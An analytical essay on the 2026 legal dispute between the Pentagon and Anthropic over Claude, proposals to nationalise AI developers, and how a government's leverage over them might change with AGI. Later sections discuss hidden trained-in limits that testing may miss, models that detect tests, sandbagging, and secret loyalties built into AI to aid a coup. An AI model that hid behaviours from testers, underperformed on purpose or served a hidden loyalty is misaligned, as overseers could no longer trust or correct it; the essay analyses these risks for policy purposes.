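She also found that the risk assessment rested on a mistake about the technology. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But a deployed model is static, and Anthropic can't access it. To change it, the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it. The government stopped defending the original claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

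That is a more plausible risk, since testers could miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But it applies to any model whose workings the customer can't fully inspect, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. The government was left with its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic in particular.

Lin concluded that the distrust came from the company's public criticism, and that the punishment violated the First Amendment. The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused quietly. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute reached the press, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

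The government had also failed to follow the required procedure. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. As the statute requires, Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing showed that he had considered any. Lin also held that the government violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without first giving it a chance to respond.

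The judge's ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from another supplier, provided it did so lawfully. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Katsas read "manipulate" broadly, to mean "arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in Anthropic's later petition. According to the National Law Review's summary, he held that Anthropic manipulates the product's design and operation by training Claude to refuse some tasks.

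On this reading the company's motives don't matter. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed Congress was concerned with hostile conduct. Katsas replied that "manipulate" doesn't always imply bad intent, and that the definition uses the word twice, once for what someone does to a product and once for the effect on how it works. He thought the wording of section 3252 more clearly required hostility, so the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that law.

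The ruling shifted the argument from usage restrictions to limits trained into the model. The two prohibitions that Anthropic refused to drop were contract terms that the Pentagon could read, whereas limits inside a model are harder to inspect. During oral argument, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to make it refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised under the contract.

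*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critique by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the court relied on Anthropic's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals that the company had since resolved. The one such incident in Lin's account involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, so it is modest evidence that Anthropic would obstruct the military through Claude Gov.

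The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure would work. He could make a "clean break" and avoid a slow, expensive review of every system that used Claude. On due process, it held that the government could act first and hear the company afterwards because the need was urgent. Anthropic eventually responded, but its answers didn't change Hegseth's decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. She applied that rule to "or otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that the phrase covers only manipulation that is intentionally subversive or deceptive. She argued that the majority's reading would leave the statute's references to hostile conduct without effect. She warned that the government could then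 designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked, even if the restriction was lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

According to the Clearinghouse's summary, Henderson argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this seems to be a slip for "did not". At oral argument, she had said she couldn't see "any evidence of maliciousness", Law & Crime reported.

Her reading seems to fit the list better. If "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, it already includes sabotage and malicious code, so Congress had little reason to mention them separately. The majority's best evidence is that Congress wrote "any person" in the newer law where the older one says "adversary". But that change may only widen who can pose a risk, for example to include a disloyal American employee, without changing what they must do to pose one.

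The broad reading could apply well beyond AI. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review suggest that the government could designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. The statute still requires findings that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but this offers limited protection if judges defer to the secretary as readily as they did here.

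### Where the courts conflict

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes, but the courts disagree about why the government acted. Katsas found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Anthropic published calls for limits, so he concluded that the refusal to sign was the cause. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the continued negotiations, reasoning that officials who really feared sabotage were unlikely to say on 4 March that a deal was close.

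Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, since Hegseth made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the clause and didn't ask the company to promise silence. Michael's memo supports Lin's view because it cites the company's behaviour in the press. Lin was also judging a wider set of actions, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which are harder to explain as a response to a failed contract.

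On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Courts rarely grant such petitions, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks that the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances. The court had not announced a decision by 18 November.

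In California, Lin's ruling led to a permanent injunction, and a later article in the National Law Review reports no further action there. The government had appealed her temporary order in April, but both sides asked the appeals court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The surviving designation doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

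### Why the DPA question remains open

The government punished Anthropic by refusing to do business with it and never issued a DPA order that a court could review. It came closest to compelling the company on 27 February, when Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered to help with a transition, so the threat was never tested.

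Exclusion was still a serious threat. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, and the company estimated that the full restrictions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. But the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. Exclusion also failed to get the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude. Officials elsewhere in the government soon wanted Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it around April.

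Neither court had to decide whether the president can order a developer to remove usage restrictions or retrain a model. Section 4713 lets the government reject a product, which is a different power from requiring a company to make another one. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning might help a developer resist a DPA order. If trained-in limits are part of Claude's design, as the majority held, a developer can more easily argue that a retrained model would be a new product.

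## Could the government take over an AI developer?

If Congress authorised it, federal agents could take over a developer's data centres and copy its model weights. Building the next model would be harder, because the researchers who know how to do it could resign. The government has not come close to such a takeover. By December 2026 it had a voluntary accord with the leading developers and a task force to coordinate policy, and it had discussed owning shares without settling the question.

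### Voluntary promises

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. They promised to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their systems don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the accord is voluntary and the government has no legal way to enforce it.

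The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work before there are standards to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, arguing that its audits and safety evaluations rely on prerequisites the framework doesn't state.

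Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The name is misleading, because the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing legal authorities (Cybernews, *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*). It therefore gives the Force no new power over developers. The Force's recommendations are due within 120 days, by February 2027.

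Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", and the task force is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents submitted through the State Department's website during testing. Reports would help officials learn about such failures sooner, but wouldn't let them decide what a company trains or whom it serves.

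### Officials inside the company

The government could learn more by putting its own people inside an AI developer, as it already does with weapons manufacturers. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes how the Defense Contract Management Agency places staff at contractors' sites to monitor production and quality. Officials at an AI developer could watch training runs and hear about new capabilities before the public did. They would still depend on the company's engineers to explain what they saw, and they would need separate legal authority to stop anything.

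The Pentagon's influence over weapons manufacturers also comes from being their main customer. Frontier AI developers have millions of other customers, so they can afford to lose a government contract, as Anthropic did.

Wong and Shroff's *What happens if America nationalizes AI*, published in The Atlantic in spring 2026, used the term "soft nationalization" for a range of ties between the government and AI companies, including board appointments, military contracts and federal officials embedded in the companies. Claw Times, in its summary of the article, gives the example of Paul Nakasone, a retired director of the National Security Agency who sits on OpenAI's board. But OpenAI chose to appoint him, and a retired official doesn't take orders from the government. The Army has also recruited technology executives, including one from OpenAI, into a special detachment, which could give the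 companies influence over the Army as easily as the reverse. These ties make cooperation easier, but either side can end them, so "nationalization" is a strong word for them.

### Shares and vetoes

A government that owns shares in a company has a claim on its profits but may have little say in its decisions. In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which made it the largest shareholder. The stake is passive, with no board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). A month earlier, the Pentagon had also become the largest shareholder in the rare-earth mining company MP Materials by investing $400 million.

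The government took a different approach when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. It obtained a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as plant closures without holding an ordinary ownership stake. A golden share in an AI developer might let officials block a sale of the company or the transfer of its weights abroad. However, a veto can only block a company's actions, so it would not have helped the Pentagon get a version of Claude without limits.

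OpenAI itself suggested giving the government shares. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted leading AI companies each to give 5% of their equity to a public fund (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's contribution would have been worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use such shares to seed Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (Semafor, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*). Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic. When TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A public fund would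 probably need an act of Congress, and Democrats won majorities there in November.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government money and perhaps a reason to protect the company. Critics object that the government would then be both regulator and shareholder. An administration that had promised voters a dividend from OpenAI's growth might hesitate to delay an unsafe model.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger stake. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of major AI companies and give the public voting shares and board seats, according to Ufberg's *What AI nationalization could really look like*. Even this might not give the government control of Anthropic unless Congress also changed the voting rules, because the co-founders' special share can outvote all the ordinary shares.

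### Utilities and national laboratories

Congress could instead regulate a developer like an electricity company, leaving it privately owned while officials set rules on prices and access. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) argues for combining such regulation with public ownership of some of the computing infrastructure, data and model development. The government would gain a lasting say over whom the developer serves and on what terms.

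But an electricity company supplies much the same product every year, while AI developers replace their best models every few months. Bostrom argues that rule-making would be too slow if AI progress became very fast, and compares the problem to a military campaign, where commanders must respond to events as they happen. A utility regulator could require a developer to serve hospitals at a fair price, but would struggle to decide overnight whether a training run should continue.

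In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders propose full public ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies first fail in the stock market. The government would turn the research side of each company into something like a national laboratory and run the data centres like a water or power utility. Schneier and Sanders think failure is plausible because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors only slightly behind give similar models away.

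During the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the US government rescued General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG and took substantial stakes in them, which it later sold. A failing AI developer might be cheap to buy, but the government could inherit enormous bills for rented compute.

The plan suits a crash much better than a race to AGI. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers on civil-service terms and let anyone dissatisfied leave. That could work if the private market had collapsed and nobody else was hiring. If a company seemed close to AGI, its rivals would offer those researchers fortunes, and its shareholders would expect an equally large sum for the company. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, more than 150 times what the government paid for its share of Intel.

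The government could also build an AGI itself. Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Officials would then choose the research priorities and the limits on the model, but they would start without a frontier model or an experienced team. When Bostrom wrote in June 2025, no national government was publicly known to run a frontier AGI project.

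### What a seizure would capture

If the government seized the company, it could skip that initial stage. It would get the weights, the code, the training data and any computers the company owned, so it could probably keep the existing model running.

jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that keeping up with rivals would be much harder because developers have no written recipe for a leading model. Much depends on the judgement of a few specialists, who often have to guess why one training run worked and another failed. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so these specialists can join a rival whenever they like. Many are already rich and chose their employer partly for its mission, which makes it harder to retain them with money.

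jhallard imagines a government that begins by demanding access to an existing model and ends up controlling the company. The first model it gets is out of date within a few months, so it demands the latest one, which refuses some military tasks. It then forces the company to retrain the model. Engineers obey but work more slowly, and a few senior researchers leave. Investors worry that the government will take more, so the company struggles to raise money for the compute it has already ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats, and brings in security clearances and reporting rules that slow the work further. By the time the government has full control, customers and staff have moved to competitors with better models.

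This is a thought experiment, and events in 2026 only partly match it. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was a severe public confrontation, yet the company's valuation rose afterwards and its models stayed at the frontier. Investors evidently tolerated more political risk than jhallard expected. But Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demands, so its researchers never had to build something they objected to. Its success is therefore weak evidence of whether they would have stayed after a seizure.

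Wartime plant seizures worked partly because the government wanted factories to keep making what they already made. In June 1941, President Roosevelt sent the Army to take over the North American Aviation plant in Inglewood, California, where a strike had stopped the production of military aircraft. The strikers returned to work, and the government handed the plant back within a month. The workers already knew how to build the aircraft, and the designs and machines were in the factory. An AI developer's staff would have to invent the next product, and soldiers couldn't tell whether researchers were contributing their best ideas.

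The atomic programme after 1945 is a closer match because it depended on rare scientific expertise. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the laboratories and plants, but universities and companies operated many of them. OODA Loop describes a proposal to copy this for AI, with the government owning the infrastructure and private firms running it, and argues that state control would stifle experimentation. Many leading scientists left Los Alamos soon after the war, but the laboratory recovered and developed more powerful weapons. This is some evidence that a government project can survive the loss of famous researchers. However, no American competitor could hire those scientists to build a rival bomb, whereas a researcher who left a seized AI developer might soon be working for another one.

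The government could respond by seizing every leading developer at once, or by restricting where researchers may work. Many researchers hold visas, which officials could also use to pressure them. But foreign researchers could then leave the country and take their knowledge with them.

Automation might eventually make a seizure easier. jhallard contrasts a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee AI systems that do most of the research. At the second company, the government would need far fewer people to cooperate, and it could replace or threaten them. A state that waited for this level of automation might get a working AGI programme instead of a damaged one. This would also make it more dangerous for the wrong people to control the state.

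### The case for public control

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, argues that the first AGI project should preferably belong to governments. According to the note, a privately developed AGI would by default follow either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. If it followed the chief executive, and the technology gave its owner overwhelming power, one person could become a dictator. A board might not prevent this, because a chief executive with the AGI's help could outwit its members, win them over or ignore them. Even if the board kept control, it would represent the largest shareholders, who are a small fraction of society.

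Companies also have no mandate to exercise political power. Corporate boards exist to look after investments, while democracies have elections, courts and legislatures partly to restrain rulers. Forethought adds that a government would probably intervene anyway if a company came close to overwhelming power, and that a takeover planned in advance would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

That last point also weakens the case for public control. Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government could monitor it and take it over by force. Nobody in the country has similar power over a government project. Forethought proposes sharing control among several democracies, which would make it harder for any one government to abuse the system.

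### How obedient AI could help a coup

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent troops against the elected Russian leadership, but key units declined to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. Civil servants and police officers can also refuse orders, leak plans or work slowly.

AI systems could remove this protection if they did the work of those soldiers and officials and always obeyed. Bostrom warns that AGI could make coups easier by automating policing, propaganda, intelligence analysis and military work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also published by Forethought. They worry that leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, that insiders could build secret loyalties into systems other people rely on, and that a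 small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself.

A president would be well placed to demand AI systems loyal to the president, while a developer's employees would have the best opportunity to train hidden loyalties into them. Public ownership would therefore reduce some risks of a private takeover but make it easier for an elected leader to stay in power illegally. Armed forces still depend on people for most of their work, so the danger comes mainly from future systems that could replace those people.

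A public project also might not be under democratic control. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman didn't learn of it until he became president. A similarly secret AGI project could give a few officials great power before most of Congress knew the system worked.

This is another reason to care about the limits trained into a model. The same limits that lead it to refuse a general's lawful order might also stop a president from using it against his opponents. But if the company alone chooses those limits, its leaders could exempt themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend that models refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group has sole access to the strongest systems. These safeguards make sense for both public and private projects, and they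 matter more than who owns the developer.

### Bostrom's proposal for open ownership

Bostrom prefers a model he calls open global investment, in which companies develop AGI and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. The host government would still regulate the technology and could block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. Rival governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom hopes that sharing the profits would make them less desperate to win the race to AGI or sabotage the leader.

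He also argues that private ownership could be more inclusive than American nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same share, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If Americans owned the project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for global stock ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92.

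The comparison favours Bostrom's plan but doesn't show that most people would have much influence. Both figures are close to complete inequality, and the poorest people in the world own almost no stock. Financial ownership can also differ greatly from control. In Bostrom's example, a founder's share could carry 1,000 votes while an ordinary share carried one. Anthropic's planned listing has the same weakness. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives would give poorer countries even less, and that their governments or charities could buy shares for them.

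Bostrom's plan also relies on the United States keeping its promise not to seize the company. A future Congress could repeal the promise just as the company became worth seizing. He suggests spreading data centres across several countries, so that other governments could seize some of them if the United States broke its promise. This would make the promise more credible by weakening American control, so officials who regard AGI as a military asset would be reluctant to accept it.

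## Would the state's leverage shrink once a system is AGI?

AGI would probably weaken a government's power to force a developer to work for the state long before it weakened the government's power to shut the developer down. Officials can cut the electricity to a data centre without understanding the model that runs there. To get useful work from an unwilling company, they have to know whether it has complied and have a threat whose consequences they can accept, and a very capable system makes both harder.

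### When does a developer obey?

Suppose the government orders a developer to do something it would rather not do. In a simple model, the company compares the cost of obeying with the loss it expects from refusing, and it obeys when

*d* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Here *d* is the chance that officials detect the refusal, *e* is the chance that they then punish it and the punishment survives in court, *L* is the loss the punishment would cause, and *C* is the downside of obeying, which could include resignations, a damaged reputation and any harm the company expects its model to do.

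Suppose a company thinks obeying would cost it $1 billion. If it refuses openly, a threat to cancel a $200 million contract fails even if the company is sure the government will do it. A threat to cause $3 billion of losses works if the company thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of suffering them. But if the company can hide its refusal so that officials have only a 10% chance of noticing, the punishment would have to exceed $10 billion, even if it were certain to follow detection.

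The company must also be able to avoid the punishment by obeying, or it has no reason to obey. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California doubted in her August ruling that Anthropic could have avoided it. The government had told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that signing the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company. Hegseth's ultimatum implied the opposite, so the concession may be better evidence of the government's later legal strategy than of what Anthropic believed in February.

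The model assumes that a company decides as one person and that a large enough penalty would outweigh any objection. Amodei's refusal on grounds of conscience suggests that some objections to obeying may outweigh any realistic penalty. But investors and directors may weigh those objections differently, and a government that gained board seats through a bailout, as in jhallard's scenario, could have the chief executive replaced.

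### The contract and the ban

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. On 12 February 2026, two weeks before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic (2026) announced run-rate revenue of $14 billion, a figure that projects recent sales over a full year. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over the two years, the contract would have provided about 0.7% of Anthropic's annual revenue at that rate.

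Those shares soon fell. Anthropic later reported annualised revenue of $47 billion, according to *Anthropic Raises $30 Billion in Series G Funding at $380 Billion Valuation*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel. The whole contract was worth about 0.4% of that.

Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" between Anthropic and military contractors was a much larger threat because it affected other companies' decisions. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated the damage in a court declaration reproduced in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. He thought the ban would put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk if customers understood it to cover only their work for the Pentagon. It would cost Anthropic "multiple billions" if many of them feared that any dealings with the company would endanger their government contracts. He expected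 the customers most dependent on the Pentagon to cut their Claude spending by 50–100%.

The table compares these losses with the February run rate. Rao gave ranges, so the last two amounts are only illustrations.

| Loss | Amount | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, averaged over two years | $100 million a year | 0.7% |
| Contract, full value | $200 million | 1.4% |
| Ban, narrow reading | $500 million | 3.6% |
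| Ban, broad reading | $3 billion | 21% |

Rao was asking a court to stop the ban, so he had a reason to emphasise the danger. But more than revenue was at stake. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also supplied the military, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Taken literally, the ban would have cut off chips the company needed to survive, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Using several kinds of chip protects Anthropic if one supplier runs short, but does little against an order that applies to every military contractor.

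The company also needed new capital. By March it had earned just over $5 billion in total from selling its models and had spent more than $10 billion training and running them. It had raised over $60 billion from investors to cover the difference and pay for growth. Rao warned of a feedback loop in which losing customers would deter investors, and the resulting trouble raising money would drive away more customers. One large investor told him that the Pentagon had already contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

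Anthropic never faced the full penalty, because Lin blocked the government's actions within a month. The company's later growth shows that a threat of huge losses has less force when a court is likely to block it, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic could have survived losing its chips and investors.

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling made a narrower threat more credible by allowing the Pentagon to keep Claude out of defence work. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the statute has become a "potentially coercive mechanism" for government purchasing. But the ruling may not last. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major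 cases since 2018.

AGI would probably make government contracts an even smaller share of a developer's income, since the company could sell to almost every industry. The company might also earn enough to stop relying on investors. Rao said even commercially successful developers "cannot yet self-fund" the infrastructure they need. If they could, officials would lose much of their financial leverage, though the company would still need chips and electricity.

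### What can officials check?

A customer can test how a model behaves without learning everything its developer trained it to do. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test a new version of Claude Gov before the Pentagon approves it. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its responses with established baselines and human answers, without Anthropic's supervision. Once the model is in use, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't see. The Pentagon would therefore probably notice if Claude started refusing a common task.

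Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a model has a hidden limit that affects one in 1,000 requests, testers who try 10,000 requests resembling real use will almost certainly find it. If the limit affects one request in a million, the same number of tests has only about a 1% chance of finding it. Both estimates assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but a model that can recognise a test may not.

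Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit in May that Claude could contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government. The government presented no evidence of a hidden restriction, and her concern applies equally to other developers' models.

AGI would make the problem worse because officials would ask it to do work they couldn't easily judge. A general can tell when a model refuses to plan an operation, but may not be able to tell whether a plan that looks competent is the best the system could have produced. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A developer could train a model to sandbag, or the model could learn to do so without anyone intending it.

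Staff can also do worse work without openly refusing. In jhallard's scenario, resentful engineers take twice as long as usual to deliver a retrained model. Officials can count compliance documents and compare benchmark scores, but they would struggle to prove that a researcher has stopped trying. The company might then formally comply while giving up much less than the government intended.

Officials could make hidden disobedience riskier by inspecting training records, rewarding whistleblowers, and using a rival's system to examine the developer's model, if that system was reliable enough. But whistleblowers would become rarer if AI systems did most of the training and only a few people knew what the developer had told those systems to do.

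### Dependence

A threat to stop using a model is less convincing when officials rely on it. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. The software firm Palantir used Claude for its most sensitive military work. A defence official told Axios that removing Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass". After deciding to exclude Anthropic, the Pentagon gave itself about six months to complete the removal.

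Yet the Pentagon went ahead with the exclusion despite its dependence on Anthropic. Hegseth had told the company he had "many other vendors to choose from", and some customers switched quickly. One partner with an Anthropic contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The government's reliance on a developer therefore depends on how much better the developer's model is than the next-best one available. When several models can do the job, officials only have to do the work of switching once, but when only one can, they have a continuing reason to return to its developer.

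Anthropic's Mythos model came closer to that position. Anthropic briefed senior officials on it before releasing it outside the company, and later gave government partners access. It also put substantial resources into securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April 2026 to discuss working together, seven weeks after Trump had ordered every agency to stop using the company's products.

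MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that in October, seventeen former national security officials urged the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, citing the Pentagon's interest in Mythos as an example of what the government could lose by excluding Anthropic. Their argument doesn't show that Anthropic could have extracted concessions, but a much larger advantage could plausibly make officials reluctant to punish the company again.

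Wide commercial use could also weaken the state's leverage. In February, Anthropic said that eight of the ten largest companies on the Fortune list were customers and that more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year. If hospitals, banks and utilities came to rely on one developer's AGI, an order to switch it off could hurt millions of people who had nothing to do with the dispute, and officials would have to explain why they gave it.

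Dependence can also make a government more determined to take control. The Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an active operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The more the military relies on a system, the stronger that argument becomes. A government that can't do without a developer might try to take it over instead of excluding it.

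### Speed

AI companies can release several models during one lawsuit. Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, and Lin gave her final judgment six months later. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos. jhallard estimates that a frontier model falls behind its competitors within about three months, so a court order for access to February's best model could provide something much less useful by August.

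But slow courts can also hurt companies, because the government can stop buying a product immediately and the company then has to go to court to challenge the decision. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended access to Anthropic's models on a federal AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. Anthropic got temporary protection 17 days after filing its lawsuit, which was quick for a court but might be too slow for a company whose investors had already pulled out.

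Delay helps the company when officials want something it has not agreed to provide. Officials may have to prepare an order, defend it in court and wait for engineers to carry it out. AGI could increase the company's advantage if it let the company do a year of research in a few weeks, because officials would keep making demands about models the company had already replaced. They could avoid some of this by demanding access to each new model, but they would still have to check that the company had given them its best one.

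AI could also speed up the government, whose lawyers could use the same kinds of system to draft orders and analyse evidence. But people with legal authority would still have to approve the orders, and judges may be reluctant to hurry a case just because the company's products change quickly.

### What keeps a company within reach?

However capable its software, a developer has employees and buildings in some government's territory. Police can arrest its executives, and a court can freeze its accounts. Its largest data centres need so much electricity and cooling that it could hardly hide one from the grid operator or the builders. Some developers generate power with their own gas turbines, but these need fuel and permits, and officials can find them too.

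The government also has leverage over a developer's access to chips. A developer can't quickly replace its chips if suppliers stop delivering, because new orders can take months or years. jhallard thinks the government could move existing capacity to a more cooperative company within weeks, as long as that company could use it. The Commerce Department can also refuse licences to export the most advanced chips to many countries, which makes it harder for a defiant American developer to rebuild abroad.

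Rival developers strengthen the government's position because it can buy from another one if the first refuses. They might even compete to be the easiest to work with, and jhallard worries that they would then adapt their safety rules to whatever the current administration wanted. The government's position could weaken if every leading developer insisted on the same limit. If they all refused to supply models for mass surveillance, for example, officials could not switch to another leading developer, although a company with a slightly weaker model might take the contract.

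A state with its own access to similar systems could use them to search for weaknesses in the developer's networks or judge whether the developer was withholding its best work. It would also suffer less if the developer cut it off. The state wouldn't need to build an AGI itself, since it could buy several companies' systems and keep copies on its own computers.

These powers are better at stopping a developer than at getting something from it. An official can threaten to close a data centre to win a concession, but closing it would also cut off the government's own access to the system. jhallard similarly argues that hostile regulation can slow a disobedient company without making a cooperative one more capable. The state might therefore remain stronger than the company and still not get the system it wants.

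A developer with AGI could try to weaken even these powers. Its system might find weaknesses in government networks or help the company persuade voters that officials were behaving unreasonably. It could also make the company rich enough to influence elections. Open attacks on the government would be crimes and would probably unite officials against the company. Lobbying and public persuasion would be safer for the company and often legal.

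### Can an obedient developer control its system?

Even if the government gets a developer to obey, the developer's model may refuse to do the work. Executives respond to threats because they can lose money or go to prison, but fining the company doesn't by itself change how a trained model behaves. Someone has to retrain it, and retraining may fail or change something else.

Anthropic has deliberately made Claude less than fully obedient to the company. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how it wants its models to behave, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Claude may decline other instructions from the company that it considers seriously unethical. But Anthropic doesn't want Claude to resist by lying, sabotaging work or evading human control, and wants it to accept being shut down or retrained through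 the company's legitimate procedures.

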